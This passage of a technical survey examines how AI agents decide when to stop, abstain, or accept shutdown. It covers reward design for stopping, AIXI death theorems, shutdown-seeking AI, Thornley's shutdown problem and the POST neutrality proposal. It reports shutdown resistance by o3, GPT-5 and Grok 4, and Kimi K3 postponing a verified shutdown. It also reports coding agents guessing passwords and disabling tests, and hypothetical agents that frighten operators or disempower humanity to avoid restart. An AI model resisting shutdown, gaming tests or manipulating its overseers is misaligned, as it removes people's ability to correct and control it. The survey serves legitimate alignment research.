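| Learned costs without the changing discount | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The drop in the last row suggests that much of the improvement comes from better value estimates, since the only purpose of the changing discount is to make those estimates more accurate. It is less clear how best to use the learned costs, because subtracting them at every step helped in one version and hurt in the other.

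The agent gains by keeping the ride going because rewards range from 0 to 1. If the designer subtracted 1 from every reward, each step would earn at most zero, and a stop would end the losses. An agent with accurate estimates of the hidden costs could then work out which mistakes would make the passenger end the ride soonest. It would only need to compare exits, as the corridor robot does when it goes into the stairwell, and would not need any preference about shutdown itself.

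## Language models that decide when to stop

A language model usually ends its own episode, whereas a supervisor or a time limit often ends a robot's. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stops when it produces a special end token. An agent built on a language model may run commands and edit files for many steps before it declares the task done. In both cases, the model chooses when to enter the terminal state. Whether stopping is the best choice depends on how the designer rewards a correct answer, a wrong answer and an admission of failure.

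### Text as an episode

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the question plus the text so far, and each action adds one token. The reward is 1 for an end token that follows a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For a coding agent, the state is the record of commands and their results, and the agent ends the episode by submitting its work. Both kinds of episode can also end at a limit on tokens or steps.

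This reward gives the model no incentive to be brief, just as the maze robot had no incentive to hurry. The model also has no incentive to give up, because an abandoned answer scores no better than a wrong one. To encourage either behaviour, designers have to change the rewards for the different ways an episode can end or add a penalty for each step.

### An image model with a DONE action

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, trained BAGEL, a model that can both draw and interpret images, to check and correct its own pictures. Given a request such as "a clock below a tv", the model draws a first image and writes a short assessment of it. It then chooses either EDIT or DONE. If it chooses EDIT, it writes an instruction for a correction and carries it out by drawing a new image. If it chooses DONE, it returns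 the current image and the episode ends. The episode also ends after three edits.

The model first learned this routine by imitating 29,529 examples. In the reinforcement learning that followed, it made 16 attempts at correcting each first image. A separate program, the verifier, gave every image a score of 1 if it met the request and a score below 0.5 if it did not. The reward for an attempt was

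R = final score + 0.3 × (sum of improvements) + 0.3 × (sum of improvements except the largest) − 0.5 × (sum of losses) − 0.5 if the model chose DONE on a failing image.

Suppose the first image fails with a score of 0.25. The returns are

- DONE at once: 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25
- three edits that change nothing: 0.25
- one edit that repairs the image, then DONE: 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 1.225

If the first image is already correct, the model gets a return of 1 whether it chooses DONE or makes three harmless edits. Running out of rounds carries no penalty, so a model that is unsure about an image does better to keep editing.

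Unlike potential-based bonuses, the bonuses for improvement do not cancel out, so a model that repairs the image, spoils it and repairs it again gets a reward of 1.3, slightly more than the 1.225 for repairing it once. But spoiling the image is worthwhile only if the second repair succeeds more than 94% of the time, and even at the end of training only 38% of edits to failing images repaired them.

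### The break-even confidence for stopping

In an appendix, Fan and colleagues compare this reward with a version that also adds a bonus for DONE when the image is correct and subtracts 0.5 for editing a correct image. They report that the two changes lowered the confidence at which stopping breaks even from 1.0 to 0.5.

We can derive these numbers from the payoffs. Let p be the probability that the current image is correct, b the bonus for a correct DONE and e the penalty for a needless edit. If we count only the payments attached to the choice itself, the expected payoffs are

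- DONE: pb − 0.5(1 − p)
- EDIT: −pe

With the penalty alone, b and e are both 0. DONE then has an expected payoff of −0.5(1 − p), which is negative unless p = 1, so the break-even is 1.0. With the bonus and the edit penalty, DONE is better when

p > 0.5 / (0.5 + b + e).

Fan and colleagues do not give the size of the bonus. A bonus of 0.5 produces their break-even of 0.5 if we leave out the edit penalty. If we include the penalty, the break-even falls to 0.5/1.5, or one third.

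These calculations also leave out what an edit does to the image. Suppose the model has one edit left, a failing image scores 0.25, and an edit repairs a failing image 38% of the time and spoils a correct one 3% of the time. The break-even is then about 0.96 under the penalty alone and 0.46 under the version with the same bonus of 0.5. The published values of 1.0 and 0.5 are a fair summary, although the exact numbers depend on these assumptions.

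### What the model learned

Fan and colleagues trained both versions for 500 updates from the same starting model, with the same prompts and random seed. They tested both on GenEval, a benchmark of requests that specify objects, numbers, colours and positions. The model trained with the bonus chose DONE on a failing image in 112 of its 116 final failures. Its accuracy was 79, compared with 82 for the model trained with the penalty alone.

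The model could have made these premature stops while correctly maximising its reward, like the corridor robot that chooses the nearer exit. GenEval has 553 prompts, so 116 failures leave 437 correct images. If nearly all of those also ended with DONE, about one stop in five was wrong, well within the one in two that a break-even of 0.5 allows.

Some wrong stops can also come from misjudging the image. When Fan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as an outside critic, without training it on either reward, it accepted 67 of 163 failing first images without asking for any edits.

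The penalty alone did not teach the model when to stop either. After 500 updates, it used an average of 3.00 of its three edits, so it almost never stopped early. It repaired 61% of the first images that failed but spoiled 9% of those that were correct. In one example from a model trained for longer, the first image correctly showed four giraffes, but the model counted three, asked for another and ended with five. If the model after 500 updates had always stopped at a correct image, its accuracy would have been at least 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.61, or about 89%. A much smaller bonus might be a better compromise. With b = 0.05 and no edit penalty, the simple formula gives a break-even of about 0.91, but Fan and colleagues did not test that setting.

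The comparison uses only one seed and half as many updates as the main experiment. It also changes two payoffs at once, so it cannot separate the effect of the bonus from that of the edit penalty. The three-point drop in accuracy corresponds to about 17 images, and another seed might give a larger or smaller difference. The change in stopping is harder to attribute to chance, since one model almost never stopped early and the other made 112 wrong stops. Changes to the reward can also have side effects. In a separate test, removing the extra credit for several improvements lowered the accuracy of the first image from 73 to 63, although the first image receives no direct training signal.

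### When to abstain

A model that cannot fix a bad answer may do better by not answering. Davidov and colleagues add an abstention action to text generation. The action ends the episode immediately and earns a fixed reward r between 0 and 1, which represents the value of passing the question to a person or a stronger model. This reward has the same role as the penalty for giving up in planning.

If the model never abstains, the value of the text so far, V, is the probability that the finished answer will be correct. Their rule is to abstain as soon as V falls below r. With r = 0.5, a model that has written half a proof should continue if it has a 60% chance of getting the answer right and abstain if it has a 40% chance. Scoring abstention as 0, a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as −1 gives the same threshold, because the expected score for answering, p − (1 − p), is negative when the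 probability of a correct answer, p, is below 0.5.

This rule is provably at least as good as never abstaining, whatever model it starts from, and strictly better if the model can reach a point where V is below r.

The rule can still stop too soon. Suppose r = 0.5 and the model is about to check its work. The check will succeed with probability 0.4, in which case the answer is certainly correct, and otherwise the answer is certainly wrong. V is therefore 0.4, and the rule abstains for a reward of 0.5. If the model ran the check first and abstained only if it failed, the expected reward would be

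0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

The model should stop exactly when r exceeds the expected value of continuing, including the option to abstain later. Here that value is 0.7, so the model should continue. The practical rule instead uses V, which leaves out the option to abstain later. Davidov and colleagues account for this omission when they compare their rule with methods that decide at one fixed point in the text. Their rule is guaranteed to do at least as well if text with a low value cannot recover before that point. Otherwise, it may do worse by up to the expected gain from recovery, which is 0.2 in this example.

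The rule is also provably optimal if no model without abstention could do better than the original one and if training carries no penalty for departing from a reference model. The first condition is very strong because, for questions with a definite right answer, the original model would have to answer correctly every question it could answer within the token limit, and so would have no reason to abstain on those questions.

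In practice, V has to be estimated, so Davidov and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the language model's internal activations whether the finished answer would be correct. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, Phi-3 answered 16% of the problems correctly when it never abstained. When it abstained on 90% of them, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the other abstention methods. For Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. Davidov and colleagues write that a lower r gives higher accuracy among the answers given, but their results suggest that a higher r does, since it makes the model abstain more often.

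### Cutting off a failing answer

The training program can also end an answer that seems to be going wrong. *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this to save computing time and avoid training on text that follows a fatal mistake. At each token, the program measures the gap between the log probability of the most likely token and that of the token the model chose. It keeps a running average of these gaps, adjusted for their usual size, and stops the answer when the average is high compared with the estimated value of the text so far. A promising answer can therefore depart further from the most likely wording before the program cuts it off.

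The program treats the cut as an absorbing failure, so the last token gets a reward of −1 and nothing after it counts. If the critic's value estimate just before the stop was 0.3, the temporal-difference error with γ = 1 is −1 − 0.3 = −1.3, and training passes this error back to the tokens that led there. Counting an outside cut as a failure is deliberate here because the program stops answers it predicts will fail, whereas it was a mistake when a robot ran out of time.

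Li and colleagues reject a penalty at every step for two reasons. The penalty would change as the model changed, which would bias the critic. The model could also avoid the penalty by changing the spread of its token probabilities instead of solving the problem. The gap, and so the penalty, would be zero if the model always chose its most likely token or if all tokens were equally likely. They did not test either objection by training a model with such a penalty. Their own method only weakens the incentive to manipulate the spread, because a model can also avoid being cut off by keeping its gaps small. They found that with their method the model's choices stayed more varied than under ordinary PPO training.

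With a 7-billion-parameter model, ESPO scored 46.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while PPO scored 45.3%. ESPO also generated 22% fewer tokens during training. Without the reward of −1 at the stop, ESPO's score fell to 43.7%. Stopping answers at random at the same rate gave a score of 42.4%.

In tests with a smaller model, the program stopped some answers that would have been correct, on average 2.7% of each batch. It aims to stop 25% of answers, so at that rate about one stop in nine is a mistake. It can also miss errors that the model makes with confidence, because the gap is then close to zero.

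### Rewarding the earliest correct stop

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ESTAR*, shorten answers that are going well. They found that 71% of reasoning texts had reached their final answer by the halfway point. They therefore taught a model to insert a stop token wherever it could already answer, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes its reasoning and proposes one or more stopping points.
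2. At each proposed point, the program makes the model give an answer.
3. The earliest proposal that leads to a correct answer ends the episode.
4. That proposal earns a bonus, which is larger the earlier it comes.

The reward also includes terms for accuracy and correct formatting. A proposal that leads to a wrong answer earns no earliness bonus and does not end the episode, so the model cannot gain that bonus by giving up. This avoids the problem with the DONE bonus, where a wrong stop ended the episode.

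During training, the program can check answers against the known solutions. After training, the model can stop only if a separate classifier predicts that further reasoning is unlikely to change the answer. Across four datasets, the average reasoning length fell from 4,799 to 1,290 tokens, while accuracy fell only from 74.9% to 74.2%. A length penalty that Wang and colleagues used for comparison kept 97% of the original accuracy but shortened the reasoning only by a factor of 1.4.

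### Length penalties that cost accuracy

A length penalty is a step penalty with each token as a step. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a clear case of harm from training Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token. The table shows the results before training and after 50 training steps. The last column applies the reward formula to the published averages.

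| Benchmark | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% → 35.6% | 78.4 → 29.4 | 0.15 → 0.21 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% → 8.1% | 97.3 → 39.5 | −0.33 → −0.12 |
| MultiArith | 97.8% → 83.9% | 41.3 → 17.7 | 0.77 → 0.75 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% → 54.3% | 40.1 → 16.6 | 0.44 → 0.46 |

On three of the four benchmarks, the model became less accurate but earned a higher reward. With a penalty of 0.005 per token, cutting 49 tokens from a GSM8K answer raises the reward by 0.245, which offsets a fall in accuracy of up to 24.5 percentage points. On GSM-Hard, where full answers had a negative average reward, the model would have earned an even higher reward by stopping immediately without answering. The model was very small and the penalty per token was high, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

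Many designers apply the length penalty only to correct answers. In the standard form described by *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a correct answer of length L earns 1 − γL, where γ is here the penalty per token, and a wrong answer earns 0. A correct answer is then better than giving up as long as γL is below 1. But the model can still gain by giving a shorter answer that is less likely to be correct. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, a 500-token answer that is correct 90% of the time earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average, while a 100-token answer that is correct 60% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The paper finds that adding a length penalty to the correctness reward often reduces performance, partly because the penalty does not match the difficulty of the question.

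The reward for exceeding the maximum length also affects when a model should stop. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that exceeds the maximum length, and adjusts the reward for length only when the answer is correct. Suppose a model near the limit can guess now, with almost no chance of being right, or continue and either finish correctly with probability c or exceed the limit. If we ignore the length adjustment, the expected reward is about 0 for guessing and c − (1 − c) for continuing, so the model should guess whenever c is below 0.5.

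As answers get shorter, accuracy may hold steady at first and then fall quickly. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that some answers stayed correct with 90% less reasoning, but that accuracy "collapses sharply" once answers are shorter than the model needs. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the developers of Light-R1 limited the reward for shortening correct answers to avoid a "length collapse" early in training.

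Shortening reasoning does not always reduce accuracy. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each reasoning step raises the probability of the correct answer and puts most of the penalty on steps that contribute little. This cut reasoning length by 64.3% on average while accuracy rose by 5.7%. The harm in the earlier cases therefore seems to come more from penalizing useful and useless tokens equally than from shortening itself.

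### Coding agents that stop too late

Coding agents often have the opposite problem: they keep working after the code is correct. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, recorded every version of the code that agents produced while fixing bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. They later ran the benchmark's tests on each version, without showing the agents the results. In successful runs by the two main models, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the code was correct. Two commercial models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, had medians of 54% and 36%.

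Extra steps can be useful. The agents could not see the benchmark's tests, and they spent about half or more of the extra steps checking their work. For Qwen3-Coder on the Python tasks, the first edit was correct in 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct version. Always stopping after the first edit would have lowered its success rate from 44% of all tasks to about 36%. For Laguna-XS.2 on tasks in several programming languages, the rate would have fallen from 48% to about 25%.

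In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent kept working, broke the code and submitted a wrong solution. Cim and colleagues treat the measured delay as an upper limit on what better stopping could save, since a real agent has to decide when to stop without knowing the test results.

Continuing is harder to justify when the agent cannot finish the task. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, added obstacles, such as read-only source files, to repair tasks that the agents could otherwise solve. They tested eight models with a limit of 80 steps. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agent gathered enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs, but in 33.5% it continued until it reached the limit. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

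Chen and colleagues attribute this persistence to training that rewards finished tasks. This is plausible. If such training gives no reward for admitting failure, the abstention reward is 0, and the expected value of continuing never falls below that. But they tested already-trained models, so their experiments do not show how the persistence arose.

The researchers added a tool for asking a person for help, with instructions that made this an acceptable way to end. The share of runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests after the evidence was clear fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. A few agents asked for help on problems that would have cleared if they had tried again. Agents could already end a blocked task by submitting it as unverified, so the improvement came from a clearer exit and the instructions to use it, without any change in training rewards.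 However, Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool and needed a separate program to prompt it when the evidence appeared.

A more general remedy would be to estimate the chance of success while the agent works. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model score unfinished coding runs against criteria written for each task. They trained an agent on these scores after only 40 steps per run. The agent solved 51.6% of the test tasks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on complete runs, and its training used 52.7% fewer tokens. The scores only have to rank attempts at the same task, and during training they matched the final test results on about 61% of the pairs compared. A ranking is not enough for an abstention rule, which has to compare the probability of success with a fixed reward. If every attempt at a task is likely to fail, even the best-ranked one may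 be worth abandoning.

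## Agents that reason about their own shutdown

A coding agent chooses when to submit its work, but an operator can also shut it down before it finishes. An agent that can foresee this may try to prevent the shutdown, or to cause it if continuing has a low enough value. Researchers studied these incentives first in idealised agents that plan perfectly and later in experiments, so much of this work consists of theorems and untested proposals.

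### Death as missing probability

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer can run AIXI exactly. At each step, it takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. It gives every possible environment a weight, higher for simpler ones, and updates these weights as percepts arrive. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

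The probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than one, because some of the programs it considers run forever without producing another percept. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. If the only possible percepts have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the chance of death is 0.1. In general,

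chance of death after action a = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | history, a),

where ν gives the probability of each percept e. The interpretation makes sense because a policy chooses each action in response to the percepts so far. If no percept arrives, the agent cannot act again.

Martin and colleagues also define death as an absorbing state in which the agent receives the same percept forever, with a fixed reward r_d. They prove that the two definitions are equivalent for a value-maximising agent if r_d = 0. The proof adds a death percept to the environment, assigns it the missing probability and makes it repeat forever once it occurs. Every policy keeps its value because the new percepts add only zeros. Stopping the sum and earning zero forever were also equivalent in the corridor, but here the zero follows from the missing probability rather than from a designer's choice.

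### From self-preservation to suicide

Two further theorems concern AIμ, an agent that plans like AIXI but already knows the true environment. Suppose it can either work, which earns 0.6 at every step forever, or press a button that is certain to kill it at once. With γ = 0.9, the two actions are worth

- with rewards between 0 and 1: 6 for working and 0 for dying
- with 1 subtracted from every reward: −4 for working and 0 for dying

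The agent works in the first case and presses the button in the second. Martin and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. As in the corridor, adding a constant changes the best policy because the reward after the end stays at zero.

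The self-preservation theorem does not cover risks short of certain death. Suppose AIμ can earn 0.05 per step safely, or 1 per step with a 50% chance of dying before each payment. With γ = 0.9, the safe option is worth 0.5 and the risky one about 0.91, so the agent takes the risk even though all its rewards are positive.

AIXI does not know the true environment, and surviving can make it underestimate its risk of death. Suppose it starts out considering two environments equally likely, identical except that one kills the agent with probability 0.1 at every step and the other never does. After it survives 20 steps, its probability for the dangerous environment has dropped from 50% to about 11%, and its estimated chance of death at the next step from 5% to about 1%. If the environment is dangerous, the chance is still 10%. Only death would be evidence for the dangerous environment, and the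 agent can't learn from its own death.

Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of dying from the actions it takes goes to zero, even when the true chance does not. AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it. For example, if the only danger is a cliff and AIXI never jumps, it never gets evidence about what jumping would do.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. They add that an agent seeking its own destruction would also be a risk. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) raises the more practical objection that such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful, since it shuts itself down instead of working.

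### Shutdown as the only goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, and making them useful by putting obstacles between them and their off-switch. For example, the designer might lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and open the safe once the AI has completed enough tasks. The AI then works because working is its easiest way to reach the button. The proposal is philosophical, and they did not train an agent to test it.

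One of the three benefits Goldstein and Robinson claim is that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. A designer could define it as computer usage below some threshold, place a button in the training environment and give the agent a large reward for each press. The same goal would suit an AI for any task. But they admit that the AI might learn to value the button press itself, and then disconnect the button so it could keep pressing it.

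They also expect an AI whose goal is to shut down to show less of what they call entrenchment. An AI that has to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it always has a reason to make more or to count them again. An AI that has shut down can't take further precautions. Before then, it is unlikely to believe wrongly that it has succeeded, because an agent that is still thinking can tell that it is still running.

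The remaining benefit is that the goal acts as a tripwire. If the AI learns to break cryptographic codes, it will open the safe and shut down instead of using the skill against people. Its designers then know that it has a dangerous ability, and they can build a better safe for the next version.

### Misbehaving in order to be shut down

In the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues objected that an agent that wants to be shut down will manipulate people into shutting it down. It might frighten them, or work so badly that they give up on it. The agent would then be unsafe, useless or both.

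In a draft of their paper, Goldstein and Robinson replied that successful manipulation would do no significant harm, since its only result would be a shutdown. This ignores any harm the agent does to persuade people. The published version instead treats manipulation as a fault in the environment, which designers can correct after each failure. If an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, designers can change the next version so that it gains less by misbehaving than by working. One method is a slow shutdown, in which the operators first reduce the AI's computing power so far that it cannot speed up the process.

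Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at shutdown and has a discount factor of γ = 0.99. It can reach shutdown by finishing its work, which takes 100 steps and is worth 0.37, or by frightening the operators, which takes 5 steps and is worth 0.95. If the operators respond to misbehaviour by delaying shutdown another 200 steps, frightening them is worth only 0.13, and the agent does better to work. The delay has to exceed 95 steps in this example, and longer tasks need longer delays. The delay has no effect on an agent that can force a quick shutdown.

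Goldstein and Robinson argue that critics would have to show that no environment can make the proposal work. This seems to misplace the burden of proof, since a single failure with a very capable agent could be serious. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development, to test whether the training process is safe, and then deploying AIs with other goals. This avoids the loss of usefulness, but the deployed AIs would lack the tripwire.

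The draft drew several objections on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. One commenter wrote that training a general model to seek a button in a simple grid world would teach it to seek the button only in that world. The commenter also asked what shutdown would mean for a system built from many separate calls to a language model. It could mean ending one call, halting the program that makes the calls, or deleting every copy of the model. In reply, Goldstein and Robinson suggested that an agent with a running memory counts as shut down when it stops adding to that memory.

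The commenters also worried that an agent could create other programs that keep running after it has shut down, and that programs that don't seek shutdown would last longest. Goldstein and Robinson answer that an agent building a successor would face the same safety problems as people do, and would therefore give it the same goal. But an agent that wants only its own shutdown has little reason to care what its successor does afterwards.

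The most serious objection is that a switched-off computer is not a true terminal state, because people can restart it. Suppose each step of running has a cost of 1 for the agent, and there is a 10% chance that people will restart it after shutdown and run it for another 1,000 steps. The expected cost of a restart is 100, so the agent would keep running for up to 100 more steps if it could use them to make a restart impossible. A commenter pointed out that it might disempower humanity to prevent a restart and then shut down. The draft argues that attacking people first would make shutdown less likely, because people might stop the agent from reaching its goal. That risk may deter a weak agent, but it would not deter an agent that expects to win.

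### Why ordinary preferences lead to interference

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks more generally when an agent will leave its shutdown button alone. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His three theorems suggest that this combination is hard to achieve.

In the setting for the First Theorem, the agent has three actions, which affect only the probability that someone presses the button. The table gives an example in which continuing to run is worth 10 to the agent and the value of being shut down varies.

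| Action | Chance of pressing | Shutdown worth 4 | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 9.4 | 10 | 10.2 |
| Leave alone | 0.5 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 4.6 | 10 | 11.8 |

"Prevent" has the highest value if the agent prefers to keep running, and "cause" does if it prefers shutdown. The agent has a reason to interfere unless the two outcomes have exactly the same value. The theorem extends this to agents whose preferences need not come from numerical values.

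Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the theorem's six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
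- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It cares about the results of interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

The Second Theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference between shutting down and continuing to run. For example, an agent that is indifferent between shutdown and a future in which it collects ten coins will prefer to keep running if it would collect eleven. Soares and colleagues considered a correction term that would restore indifference whenever such a preference arose, but found that the agent would then act as if shutdown were impossible and have no incentive to keep its shutdown button working.

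The Third Theorem shows that agents patient enough to be useful will accept losses now to influence the shutdown button later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses. Suppose an agent can cut the chance of a shutdown 20 steps from now by 0.4, and the shutdown would mean a loss of 6. The expected benefit is 2.4 at that time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agent would give up at most about 0.3 now to get it, but with γ = 0.99 it would give up as much as about 2.

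Thorstad argues that the proofs, which he doesn't dispute, show less about catastrophic risk than they seem to. His main point is that a request to shut down gives the agent information. Suppose that running is worth 10 and shutdown 4, and that the request makes the agent think there is a 10% chance that continuing would cause a disaster worth −100. Running is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, so the agent prefers to shut down. An agent that respects human wishes may also prefer not to resist a request, and that preference violates the last of the six conditions. These replies assume an agent that cares about disasters, trusts the people who warn it or wants to obey them. Thornley starts from the worry that training may fail to produce such an agent, so they disagree mainly about how badly training is likely to fail.

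### No preference between lengths

The theorems assume that the agent can compare any two outcomes and either prefer one or be indifferent. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They want an agent that has preferences between many trajectories (courses of events) of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. They call this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST).

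Preference can be defined by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Unlike exact indifference, this lack of preference should persist when one option improves slightly. For example, the agent always takes eleven coins over ten when both episodes last eight steps, but chooses randomly between a four-step episode and an eight-step one, whether the longer one offers ten coins or eleven.

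An ordinary reward function cannot require random choice, since always choosing the better exit gives at least as high a return. Thornley and colleagues therefore group episodes into series and lower the reward for lengths the agent has already chosen often. In the i-th episode of a series, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

Here N is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length in the series, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in an episode of this length. The number λ lies between 0 and 1. If the agent had chosen all lengths equally often, N would equal (i − 1)/k and the first factor would be 1.

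Suppose there are two lengths, λ = 0.9, and the agent has chosen the short length three times and the long one once. In the fifth episode, the factor is 0.9 for the short length and about 1.11 for the long one. The agent cannot use this to alternate between the lengths, because it cannot tell one episode from another. Its best policy is to choose each length with probability 0.5 and then collect as much as it can. Over 64 episodes, the expected total reward is about 67 under that policy and about 19 if the agent always chooses the same length. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy under this scheme chooses all lengths equally often and collects the maximum for each.

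### The gridworld experiments

In their main experiment, an episode on a small grid lasts four steps unless the agent steps on a button that delays the end by another four. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short episode and 3 in a long one. They measure two things:

- Usefulness is the fraction of the available coin value that the agent collects, where "available" means available in an episode of the length it chose.
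- Neutrality is the entropy −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), where P(l) is the probability of length l. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even choice and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one.

They trained ten agents with the new reward and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of each coin. Each agent trained for 131,072 episodes, in 2,048 series of 64. They used REINFORCE, which adjusts action probabilities directly, because standard methods based on action values cannot learn a random policy.

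| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| New | 0.995 | 0.900 |

A neutrality of 0.199 corresponds to pressing the delay button about 97% of the time, and 0.995 to a split of about 46 to 54. The agents with the new reward needed about as many episodes to become useful as the other agents did, so Thornley and colleagues conclude that making an agent neutral takes little extra training in this setting.

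Because a designer may not know m, the best possible result for each length, Thornley and colleagues ran another test without dividing by m. They varied the value of one of two coins from 0.01 to 100 and kept the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values between 0.1 and 10. But a neutrality of 0.5 is far from an even choice, since the agent then chooses the less common length only about 11% of the time.

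### From random choice to accepting shutdown

An agent that delays its shutdown half the time doesn't sound safe. Thornley and colleagues argue that the randomness would not carry over to real shutdowns, because resisting usually costs something and cannot guarantee a particular length. Suppose people will shut a robot down early with probability 0.5. It collects 2 coins if they do and 10 if they don't. By guarding its off-switch, it can cut the probability to 0.1, but the effort costs it one coin in either case. The expected numbers of coins are

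- leaving the switch alone: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6
- guarding the switch: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2

An ordinary agent tries to stop the shutdown switch from being pressed. An agent that satisfies POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories) should compare its options separately for each episode length. Leaving the switch alone earns it 2 coins instead of 1 if the episode is short and 10 instead of 9 if it is long, so it leaves the switch alone.

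This step rests on further assumptions, and the gridworld experiments did not test it. The agent must be unwilling to give anything up to shift probability between outcomes it has no preference between. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent without this trait to a person who decides to settle a question with a coin toss and then pays to bias the coin. Resisting must also bring no benefit apart from the extra time. If seizing more computers both protected the agent and helped it collect more coins in an episode of any length, the agent could prefer to resist. Thornley and colleagues call their argument plausible but "somewhat speculative".

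Thorstad objects that neutral agents waste opportunities. In the main gridworld, an agent that always presses the delay button can collect coins worth 3 per episode, while a neutral one averages 2.5. The usefulness measure doesn't capture this loss because it compares each episode only with others of the same length. If the long episode offered 100 and the short one 1, a neutral agent would average 50.5, about half of what it could get. Thornley and colleagues chose the measure deliberately, because an agent that always took the longer episode would have the preference they want to avoid. They claim that training a neutral agent takes little extra time, but Thorstad is objecting to the coins the agent gives up once trained.

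Thorstad also describes a later test by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who used the same kind of reward to train neural-network agents. These agents scored close to the maximum on both usefulness and neutrality, though still in gridworlds.

### Shutdown requests to language models

Other researchers have tested how language models that were not trained for neutrality respond to shutdown. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), which Thorstad summarises, thirteen models solved a series of mathematics problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining exactly how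 to comply, so unclear instructions may partly explain it.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to respond. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests in one set of coding tasks, 3.6% in a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

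Some models continued even after confirming the signature. Kimi K3 postponed one shutdown on the grounds that its finished repair was still "unsubmitted". In another case, it was asked to shut down because its token budget was nearly exhausted, and it tried to finish faster. These responses fit an agent that values completing its task, but Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons don't establish its motives. The tests also measured whether models obeyed a shutdown request, while Thornley's theorems concern attempts to influence whether anyone makes one.

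In a smaller set of tests, the models could not check who had sent a request. Biyani and colleagues also planted false shutdown requests in files the models read, and the right response to these was to carry on. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to comply, signature available | Failed to comply, no signature | Stopped on a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
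| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
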